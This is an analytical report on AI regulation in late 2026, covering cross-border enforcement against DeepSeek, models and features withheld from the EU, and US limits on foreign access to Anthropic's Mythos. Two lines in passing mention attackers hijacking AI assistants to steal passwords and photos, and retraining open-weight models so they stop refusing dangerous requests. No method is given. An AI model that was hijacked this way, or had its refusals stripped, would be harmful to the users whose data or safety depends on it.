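Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's review was due by 11 March. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a different kind of law from California's and New York's, a Colorado act against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring. The federal government joined the case, in what appears to have been its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*).

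The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional right to equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. This argument did not concern Colorado's power over companies elsewhere.

The court has not ruled on that argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court decided whether to block the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The replacement removed many of the disputed provisions (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature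 Again Amends Landmark AI Law*), which may leave the court little or nothing to decide.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If the task force sues, it may invoke the First Amendment. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, Manatt lists California's law among the task force's possible targets and expects the task force to argue that the states are compelling speech or restricting it because of its content. That argument would fit Colorado's original law better than a duty to report a serious incident confidentially to a state office. The duty to publish a safety framework is more vulnerable because it makes a company speak in public.

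The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. Six months after it was issued, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found that they were doing so increasingly often.

Congress could override the California and New York laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would displace existing and future state AI laws, according to CSIS. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

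That wording would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since their frameworks cover how developers manage risks during development and internal use. The states could try to preserve the duties that begin when a model is released. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both laws also let state officials accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a developer could follow a single reporting standard if Congress or a federal agency created one.

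Congress had not passed any such law by early December, and some federal proposals would leave stricter state rules in place. For now, a French company with customers in all three states should prepare to comply with three frontier AI laws in 2027.

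## What can a regulator do about a developer with no local presence?

European regulators have dealt with a developer much like the Chinese laboratory in the New York example. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company with no offices outside China. In January 2025 its chatbot became popular worldwide within days of the release of its R1 model, and authorities across the EU tried to make the company follow European law. They relied on privacy law and, in one Italian case, consumer law. None used testing rules, and the AI Act's duties for GPAI models did not begin until that August. But a regulator enforcing testing rules against a company with no local staff or property will face the same practical problem.

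### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and it claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it.

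Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that DeepSeek's app was no longer available but that its website still worked for people who already had an account. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. A similar question is still open under the AI Act.

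The Garante found several breaches, including an inadequate privacy policy, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of an EU representative. It banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it since.

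DeepSeek's website was apparently still working in Italy more than ten months after the ban. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. On 10 December 2025, its officials typed an Italian greeting into the chatbot and added the reply to the case file (AGCM, 2025).

DeepSeek cooperated with this second authority, the AGCM. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing and promised permanent warnings in Italian. It also promised Italian terms of use, shown by default to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The AGCM noted that this would be the site's first national version. In its press release of 30 April, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the AGCM announced that it had closed the case without finding an infringement. It accepted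 DeepSeek's promises even though another Italian authority has forbidden the company to process Italians' data.

### Investigations in other countries

Christakis and Raj list twelve other EU countries where DeepSeek faced inquiries, complaints or official warnings by mid-February 2025. Several of these actions produced no published result. In *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate asked users to think carefully before entering sensitive data.

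Greece's data protection authority had more success with DeepSeek. On 28 May 2025, a week after the authority's interim ruling, DeepSeek reported that it had appointed the Vienna firm Prighter as its EU representative under the GDPR. The authority closed its case the next day (Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*).

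The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) tried to act against DeepSeek through Apple and Google. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the app promptly, but they could decide whether to remove it.

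Christakis and Raj reported in January 2026 that Apple and Google still offered DeepSeek's app in their German stores. The companies may have had a legal reason, because Christakis argues that Kamp cited the wrong part of the GDPR. Under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does, is not making a transfer, although it must still obey the rules on security and transparency. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that notices like Kamp's make app stores the judges of complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country while remaining acceptable in another.

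South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. At first it had to email DeepSeek, because the company had no representative there either. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 and brought it back on 28 April, after adding a Korean privacy policy, an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the regulator's record of tough enforcement, the structures for holding DeepSeek accountable, and the company's interest in the market.

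The difficulty of each demand probably mattered too. DeepSeek has given regulators documents, warnings, settings and a representative, all of which are easy to provide. But its *Privacy Policy* (2026) confirms that it still stores Europeans' data in China. Thorough safety testing of a frontier model is closer in difficulty to moving that data than to adding a warning banner, so DeepSeek's cooperation over banners is weak evidence that it would cooperate over testing.

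### Companies within reach

Apple and Google have staff and property in the EU, so a regulator can enforce an order against them. A binding order to remove the DeepSeek app from their stores would have achieved more than Kamp's notice, but people could still have used the website. A government can also have internet providers block a site, as China does with foreign services. The Garante addressed its order only to DeepSeek, not to app stores or internet providers.

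Cloud companies are a better target when they run a copy of the model in Europe and sell access to it. If a regulator ordered one to stop, its customers would lose the service immediately, but they could move to another host or rent a server and install the model themselves.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) giving duties to the repositories where developers publish weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. CEPS thinks existing law mostly covers the problem, but this proposal would probably need new legislation, because a repository is not a provider under the AI Act. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market, but that power is aimed at providers too.

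A local representative gives the regulator an address and someone to question, but little power over the developer. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a representative that has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why, so the AI Office learns of the problem but loses its EU contact for the developer.

### Why downloadable weights defeat most of these measures

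All these measures work by interrupting a service, which a company no longer needs once it has downloaded the weights. It can run the model on its own computers without an app, an account or further contact with the developer. If Hugging Face removed the files, anyone with a copy could upload them elsewhere, and a website in a country with no such rule would not have to take them down. CEPS points out that DeepSeek's weights could still be downloaded freely, including from Hugging Face, after Italy banned the app.

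CEPS treats this as a failure of enforcement, but the Garante had not ordered anyone to remove the weights. The regulator's complaint was about personal data, and running the model locally protects much of that data. A hospital in Turin that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, for example, sends no patient records to China.

The local copy makes the problem worse for testing rules. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so just as well on a server in Turin, where the developer cannot monitor how people use it. If a later test reveals a danger, the developer cannot recall the file. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

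Removing a model from the main repositories would still deter most companies from using it, because they would not build a product on a file from an anonymous mirror site that someone might have altered. It would do much less to stop criminal groups, which would take the trouble to find a copy and are the main targets of rules on dangerous capabilities.

Open weights do make it easier for a regulator to test a model. To evaluate a closed model, the AI Office may have to demand access from the developer and threaten a fine if it refuses (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can test an open-weight model without asking, as long as it has enough computers and specialists. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, and that the AI Office had struggled to get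 access to some closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model. The AI Office could test it, publish the results and warn European companies even if Moonshot never replied.

### Can the downstream company do the testing?

The companies that build a model into products are the easiest for a regulator to reach. The Commission already treats a downstream company as the provider if it brings to the EU a model that the developer has clearly excluded from the EU. EU legislators could go further and hold the downstream company responsible whenever a foreign developer ignores the Act.

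Suppose a start-up in Valencia builds a chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model. The start-up can run many tests on the finished model, and in some ways it is better placed than an API customer. Because it has the weights, it can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which gives a better idea of what someone with bad intentions could get the model to do. But it cannot repeat tests that the developer ran during training, or examine earlier versions and data that the developer never released.

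A lack of money and expertise would be a bigger obstacle. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes specialists that a ten-person company does not have. If fifty European companies used the same model, each would have to pay for the same tests. A company that found a danger could only filter the answers in its own product, and everyone else would still have the original model.

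Requiring downstream companies to repeat the developer's tests is therefore unworkable in most cases, and requiring them to choose suppliers carefully is more realistic. In February 2025, the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse advised organisations to use only transparent AI providers that can demonstrate compliance with the GDPR, and to check whether providers outside the EU had appointed a representative. An equivalent rule for testing would forbid companies to sell products built on a very capable model unless its developer or an independent laboratory had published an adequate evaluation. The Valencia start-up would then only have to check the published evaluation, and one laboratory could test the model for every company that uses it.

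Regulators would still need to know which models are inside which products. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report published in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. If European companies are adopting the models in the same way, a purchasing rule would cost much less now than after the models have spread.

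### What Chinese developers have done since August 2026

DeepSeek's privacy policy names Prighter as its representative under the GDPR and its British equivalent, but not under the AI Act. This may not be a breach, because the Act's open-source exception could cover R1 if the model did not present systemic risk. It is unclear whether R1 did. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's rise had prompted EU policymakers to consider changing the computation threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek has since released newer models. Alibaba also appears to have no publicly recorded AI Act representative for its models.

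Publication is easier to check. Every GPAI provider must publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is open. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, searched for these summaries just after enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. The group complained that summaries were hard to find even on Western developers' websites, so it may have missed some, and companies may have published others since August. A training data summary also does not replace a safety evaluation.

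It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer has answered the AI Office. In August, the office sent information requests to more than 30 unnamed companies based in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, writes that the firm also represents GPAI providers, but he does not identify them.

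### Is the Act's reach over these companies only nominal?

There is a fairly strong case that the EU's authority over DeepSeek is nominal. DeepSeek has no European office to inspect, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company whose assets are in China. The company can also do without Europe. Its worldwide downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, despite the investigations. Christakis and Raj conclude that a developer can reach a huge number of users while treating Western markets as optional.

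A regulator's best option is to rely on European business customers, which need compliant suppliers. A bank in Munich, for example, has to satisfy auditors, insurers and its own regulators, so it will want evidence that the model in its software is lawful. The AI Act requires many GPAI providers to prepare information for downstream companies, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists this among the documents they should have ready. The AI Office has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report problems. CEPS thinks pressure over market access could gradually lead open-weight developers to adopt safer release practices.

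This pressure works best on a developer that sells something in Europe. If the Munich bank pays for an API, it can demand test results and switch to another supplier if it doesn't get them, but the developer loses no revenue if the bank stops using weights it downloaded for free. Many buyers may also care more about price than documentation. The House committee found that American companies choose Chinese models for their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Those companies don't have to comply with the AI Act at home, so European banks and hospitals may be more careful, but a small European software firm might well make the same choice.

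The AI Accountability Lab found no summary from Xiaomi, which sells phones in the EU, or Alibaba, which sells cloud services there, even though their large European businesses give the Commission far more leverage over them than over DeepSeek. The lab looked only days after enforcement began. Because of that leverage, the two companies' compliance over the next year will be a better test of the Act than DeepSeek's.

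The Act has almost no practical force over DeepSeek where people download the weights, but it has more where the company wants European businesses to pay it. The House committee concluded that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the models they gave away, so the number of paying European businesses may grow. Each contract they sign gives the customer, and indirectly the AI Office, leverage over the developer because payment can be withheld.

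## Which models and features have been held back from the EU, and why?

European regulators have struggled to make DeepSeek comply with EU law while it serves Europeans. Other foreign companies have avoided such disputes by keeping a model or feature out of the EU. The best-known examples are Meta's multimodal Llama models and Apple's Siri AI. The Chinese company Tencent has also withheld several of its Hunyuan models.

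The "EU regulation" that companies and commentators often blame for these decisions includes laws with different purposes. Privacy law protects personal data, competition law controls how large platforms treat their rivals, and the AI Act regulates AI models and systems. Of these, only the AI Act requires testing, and a developer can avoid that requirement by withholding the whole model from the EU. Any effect of testing rules on availability should therefore be easiest to see there.

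### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Llama is a family of models whose weights Meta publishes for download, and the multimodal versions can process material such as images as well as text. A text-only version of Llama 3 was still due to launch in the EU, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

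Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies whose principal place of business is there. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same clause. Both policies exempt end users of products that include the models.

The clause therefore affects European developers much more than European consumers. A software company in Milan may not build a photo-editing app on Llama 4, but people in Milan may use one built by a company in Chicago. Meta says in its developer FAQ that someone who lives in the EU but works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job, though not for private projects.

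Meta's statement did not name a law. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements were the reason. This has some support, since Meta made its announcement a week after the EU finalised the Act's deadlines, and its clause does not mention the UK, which has similar privacy law but no AI Act.

But the AI Act is a poor explanation for what Meta withheld. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to text-only models, which Meta was still willing to release. In July 2024, those duties were still about a year away. Meta also let American companies sell Europeans products built on the models, so it would probably still count as the provider under guidelines the Commission later issued. If Meta had wanted to avoid testing duties, it would have had good reason to forbid those sales too.

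Privacy law is a better explanation. Photographs and recordings often contain identifiable people, so training on them raises more questions about personal data than training on an encyclopedia does. Silicon UK reports that by the time of the announcement, Meta had also halted the EU launch of its AI assistant and paused its generative AI tools in Brazil, both because of data protection concerns. Brazil had no equivalent of the AI Act, so Meta was evidently willing to withhold products over privacy law alone.

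Meta didn't need a regulator's ruling for the exclusion, because a company can withhold a model without anyone's permission. It has since lifted at least part of the exclusion. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) that on 9 July 2026 Meta renamed its API service and dropped the ban on multimodal access from the EU. The same update removed a rule that had shut out platforms with more than 700 million monthly users.

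These terms cover models that run on Meta's own computers, so they do not change the licence for Llama 4 weights that people have already downloaded. Still, the timing suggests that the AI Act was not the main obstacle, because Meta opened the API to Europeans less than a month before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers under the Act.

### Apple's Siri AI

Apple unveiled Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), they would miss features such as an app for returning to earlier conversations, new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. Apple Watch owners in the EU would not get Siri AI either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU would be unable to test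 the new features in their iPhone apps.

Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large platforms ("gatekeepers"). Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features its own services use. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and operate other apps, a rival assistant must be able to do the same with the user's consent.

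The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists the Apple products that the DMA covers as the App Store, the Safari browser, and the iPhone and iPad operating systems. It omits the operating systems of the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, and Apple offers Siri AI to Europeans on both. This is strong evidence that the AI Act did not keep Siri AI off European iPhones, because the Act's duties apply to a model however people reach it. Withholding Siri AI from those iPhones does not exempt anyone from a safety test if the same model is available on European Macs.

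Apple and the Commission disagree about who is responsible. Apple argues that EU regulators would make it let every assistant access private data directly and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let rival assistants use the same capabilities safely. It also offered to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected every proposal.

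The European Commission replies that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products, and that Apple made no concrete proposal for complying with the law and only asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. It argues that an exemption could have entrenched Apple's position while the market for AI assistants was still developing. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

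In both accounts, Apple wanted to launch Siri AI before its rivals had equivalent access, and the Commission refused. The accounts differ on whether the Trusted System Agent would eventually have satisfied the law, which the public cannot judge without seeing the proposal. Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026) takes no position on which account is more accurate.

The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but without the DMA, Europeans would very probably have the assistant on their iPhones. Apple held it back only where the DMA applies and released it elsewhere, including on European Macs. Whether Apple should have accepted the DMA's conditions is a separate question.

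Apple had reason to be cautious, because a gatekeeper that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for a model provider under the AI Act. The DMA allows security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, so Apple could not be certain that its safeguards would qualify. Apple also had a commercial interest in making rivals wait, and disappointed customers put pressure on the Commission. Markeviciute (2026) wrote that the delay had turned a Brussels debate about the DMA into a consumer issue.

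Google has the same obligation for Android. In April 2026 the Commission proposed that competing AI services should be able to carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email or ordering food. This is similar to the access that Apple calls an "extreme interpretation" of the law. But Google already had its Gemini assistant on Android phones when it received the proposal, whereas Apple could still choose not to launch.

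Apple had delayed AI features in Europe before Siri AI (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). In 2024 it held back the original Apple Intelligence features because of the DMA, and Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, criticised the decision. Those features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Apple has given no date for Siri AI. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early December.

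### Tencent's Hunyuan licences

Tencent publishes the weights of many of its Hunyuan AI models. Its licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, is dated 21 January 2025 and does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent (2025) used the same wording in its September 2025 licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0.

The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.1 permits use everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea (Tencent). The exclusion may also apply to language models, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists a text model from July 2025 under a Tencent Hunyuan Community License.

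Meta restricts Llama 4 by where a person or company is based, while Tencent restricts Hunyuan 3D by where the model is used. A French designer working in Tokyo has no rights to Llama 4 if she is still domiciled in France, but she can use Hunyuan 3D in Tokyo. If a Japanese colleague uses Hunyuan 3D on a project in Paris, Tencent's licence does not cover him.

Tencent's exclusion clause gives no reason, so any explanation is a guess. The AI Act could explain the EU's exclusion, and South Korea's AI law could perhaps explain South Korea's, although that law took effect a year after the first of these licences. Neither law can explain the UK's exclusion, and the UK has no frontier AI statute of its own.

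All three places have privacy laws that can cover foreign companies, and South Korea's privacy regulator was pressing DeepSeek to change its app within weeks of the first Hunyuan licence. But Tencent does not exclude Brazil, where the data protection law was strict enough to make Meta pause its tools. Tencent's lawyers may have picked the places where they expected the most trouble from regulators of any kind, then copied the list from one licence to the next.

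EU testing duties are unlikely to explain these exclusions. A model that produces only three-dimensional shapes doesn't meet the Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model. An image generator can meet it, but few are likely to need anywhere near the 10^25 training operations that trigger testing duties.

As with other licence exclusions, people can probably still download the weights from public sites such as Hugging Face, but a games studio in Ghent would take a legal risk by building a product on them. No regulator in the three places appears to have responded publicly, and Tencent does not appear to have lifted the exclusion.

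| Developer | Held back from the EU | Reason given | Regulators' answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rights to multimodal Llama models | "Unpredictable" regulation, no law named | No ruling needed | API opened in July 2026; Llama 4 weights apparently still excluded |
| Apple | Siri AI on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | DMA | Apple may launch if rivals get equivalent access | Still missing, with no date |
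| Tencent | Rights to several Hunyuan models | None | None known | Apparently still excluded |

### How often do developers hold models back?

The best evidence on how common withholding is comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and gives the most likely reason for each delay or non-release, based on public sources.

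They found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

The percentages correspond to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, which add up to almost 68. The total therefore seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets. In that case, at most 28 of the 56 regulatory cases can be from the UK, and at least 28 must be from the EU. Regulation would then be the main reason for holding back between 7.5% and 11% of all releases from the EU. This is a real disadvantage for European users, but about nine in ten releases arrived on time.

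The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, to identify the highest-ranked model at each point in time. It found that these models were never delayed in the UK and were delayed only once in the EU, when Anthropic brought Claude 3 Opus to its European web app 71 days after the American launch.

Anthropic gave European and American businesses API access to Claude 3 Opus at the same time, but its consumer chat service reached Europe later. A law that applied to the model itself should have delayed API access too, because an API is also a way of supplying the model. The delay probably had more to do with running a chat service for consumers, perhaps because of the personal data that people type into it.

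Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The overall average includes Meta, so the combined rate for the other three must be below 11%. One possible reason is that a company that gives away its model weights loses few sales by excluding a region, while OpenAI loses subscribers for as long as a new model is unavailable in Europe. Meta's social networks also hold a lot of personal data, which makes the company an obvious target for privacy regulators.

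Delays have generally become less common. The researchers suggest that the companies have turned from research organisations into businesses with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. They also think EU and UK regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to services built on language models. In the first five months of 2026, they found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market. The exceptions were models such as Claude Mythos that were available only through a trusted-access programme, and access to these depended more on security concerns than on European law.

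This seems to contradict Markeviciute, who wrote in June 2026 that a growing number of technology companies were delaying or withholding features in the EU. Both could be right, because the study counts model releases and she was writing about features. Privacy regulators have had several years to clarify their rules for language models. The DMA's effect on assistants built into phones is much newer, and disputes like Apple's may become more common as assistants handle more tasks on people's devices.

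### Which laws caused the delays?

The researchers identified data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers train models on personal data. They found that images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text. Meta's licences follow the same pattern, excluding Europeans only from the multimodal models.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers.

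OpenAI and Google already had legal duties under the AI Act from August 2025, and a very cautious company might have kept new models out of the EU until it was sure it could comply. None of the four companies' public releases in early 2026 came late to the EU, which suggests that they did not find the duties themselves too burdensome. This is much weaker evidence of how they will behave when they can be fined, and some of their models may have had until August 2027 to comply.

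If privacy law caused most of the delays, weakening the EU's testing duties would not have prevented many of them. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI development. She also warns that the EU's review of its copyright rules could make advanced models harder to get if the EU applies the result too rigidly.

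John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study does not estimate how much privacy Europeans gained while a developer changed its product to comply, or what they lost by waiting 71 days for a better chatbot.

### Limits of the study

The biggest difficulty is finding out why a company withheld a model. The research had to rely largely on public sources, and a company that wants weaker regulation has an incentive to blame regulation when its product is late for another reason. Apple put the DMA in the headline of its announcement. Companies have less incentive to cite a shortage of computing power, which may worry investors. Public sources therefore probably overstate the role of regulation, though a company on delicate terms with a regulator may prefer to give no reason at all.

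The study also covers only four companies, all American, so it cannot show whether Chinese developers such as Tencent behave differently. It does not cover Apple either, and because it counts model releases, it will usually miss features that are held back. A new model released in Europe on the day of its American launch, but without voice or memory, does not count as delayed.

The headline figures also count every release equally, so a small model that few people wanted has the same weight as Claude 3 Opus. They also combine short delays with permanent exclusions. The result for the highest-ranked models is therefore a better guide to Europe's access to frontier AI than the 11% figure.

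Comparing the EU with the United States can also miss effects of regulation that are felt in both places. If a developer postponed a launch everywhere to finish work required by EU law, Europeans and Americans would get the model on the same day and the study would record no delay. It would also miss a feature that a developer removed worldwide to comply with EU law.

The report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review, and the researchers call their judgments about causes tentative. A few wrong judgments would not change the main result, because 23 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation would have to be reclassified before regulation was the main explanation for fewer than half of the 68 cases. The finding about the AI Act depends less on these judgments, because most of the releases came before the Act's duties began.

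### The UK as a partial comparison

Comparing the EU with the UK helps separate the possible causes, because the UK kept similar privacy rules after leaving the Union but has no AI Act. The Act therefore has little to do with the 7% of releases that companies delayed or withheld in the UK. Without the Act, the EU would probably still have had delays on a similar scale.

The gap between 7% and 11% amounts to about 15 releases. The timing suggests that the AI Act did not cause it, since delays became less common as the Act approached and had disappeared for public releases by early 2026, when its duties were in force. The researchers attribute the gap to stricter enforcement of privacy law in the EU and slower clarification of how that law applies to language models.

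Language could explain part of the gap, since an English-language model needs less adaptation for the UK than for most EU countries. If the researchers' judgments are right, it can't explain all of it, because they found only nine cases in both markets with a main cause other than regulation, and language support was only one of those causes. The UK is also a smaller market with a single privacy regulator, so a developer can settle a privacy question there with one authority.

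Apple provides the clearest comparison between the UK and the EU. It sells Siri AI products in the UK but keeps the assistant off iPhones in the EU, and it specifically blames the EU's Digital Markets Act. The UK has its own competition regime for digital platforms, but the Act doesn't apply there.

Comparing the EU with the UK is less helpful for Meta. Its multimodal clause covers the EU but not the UK, which could reflect the AI Act, stricter privacy enforcement or both. Meta's complaint about an "unpredictable" environment would fit a mixture of the two. Privacy law still seems the more likely main cause, because Meta also held products back in the UK, at more than half its EU rate. Tencent treats the UK the same as the EU, so the AI Act cannot fully explain the restrictions on its models.

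### Since enforcement began in August 2026

The one clear new exclusion since August is HomeView, Apple's smart home display. Apple announced it on 13 October and confirmed that it would not be sold in the EU because Siri AI was unavailable on iPhones there (Charlton, 2026, *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*). This was the first time the dispute had kept an Apple device, rather than just software, out of the EU, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026).

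HomeView went on sale on 13 November in seven countries, including the UK, and costs $299 in the United States. It uses the calendar, messages and other apps on a paired iPhone or iPad to give personal answers. Much of it would therefore not work with a European iPhone, so Thesis9 advises Europeans against importing one. On 5 December, Thesis9 reported that there was still no public sign of a settlement.

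HomeView is absent from the EU because of the same dispute over the DMA, so it adds no evidence against testing rules. It also shows how one exclusion can lead to another. Apple first withheld an assistant from some devices, and four months later it withheld a new device that depended on the assistant.

No frontier model is publicly known to have skipped the EU or arrived there late between August and early December. This is weak evidence that none did, because nobody has extended the Centre for the Governance of AI's count beyond May 2026, and the press might not cover a delay that lasted two weeks or affected only an API.

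Enforcement is also at an early stage. The AI Office has asked providers for information but has not fined anyone. A developer would have more reason to reconsider the European market after a large fine, or an order to change how it tests its models, than after a request for documents.

If the AI Act did start to keep models out of the EU, the exclusions would probably look different from Meta's and Apple's. A developer trying to escape testing duties would have to withhold the whole model, including text-only use and API access, and stop its customers from building the model into products for Europeans. It would have no reason to withhold the same model from the UK. Developers would be most likely to withhold models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

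## Can a developer's home government cut off users abroad?

Meta and Apple decided what to keep out of the EU, and either could change its mind. In 2026, Europeans also lacked access to some American models for security reasons. Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a group of organisations it chose, and two months later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Anthropic could lift only the first restriction by itself.

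### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had hacking abilities that threatened security worldwide. It gave selected organisations a preview version through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their software before similar tools became common. Most of the first recipients were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). By June about 200 organisations had the preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

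*Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute was also among the early testers, so Anthropic was not simply excluding foreigners. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that the company may have wanted only the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. He said the British institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was an unknown quantity. That may explain why the AI Office had to wait, but not why large American banks received the model before European ones.

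The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and by 11 May it had met the company four or five times without getting it. Commission officials planned to ask again in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

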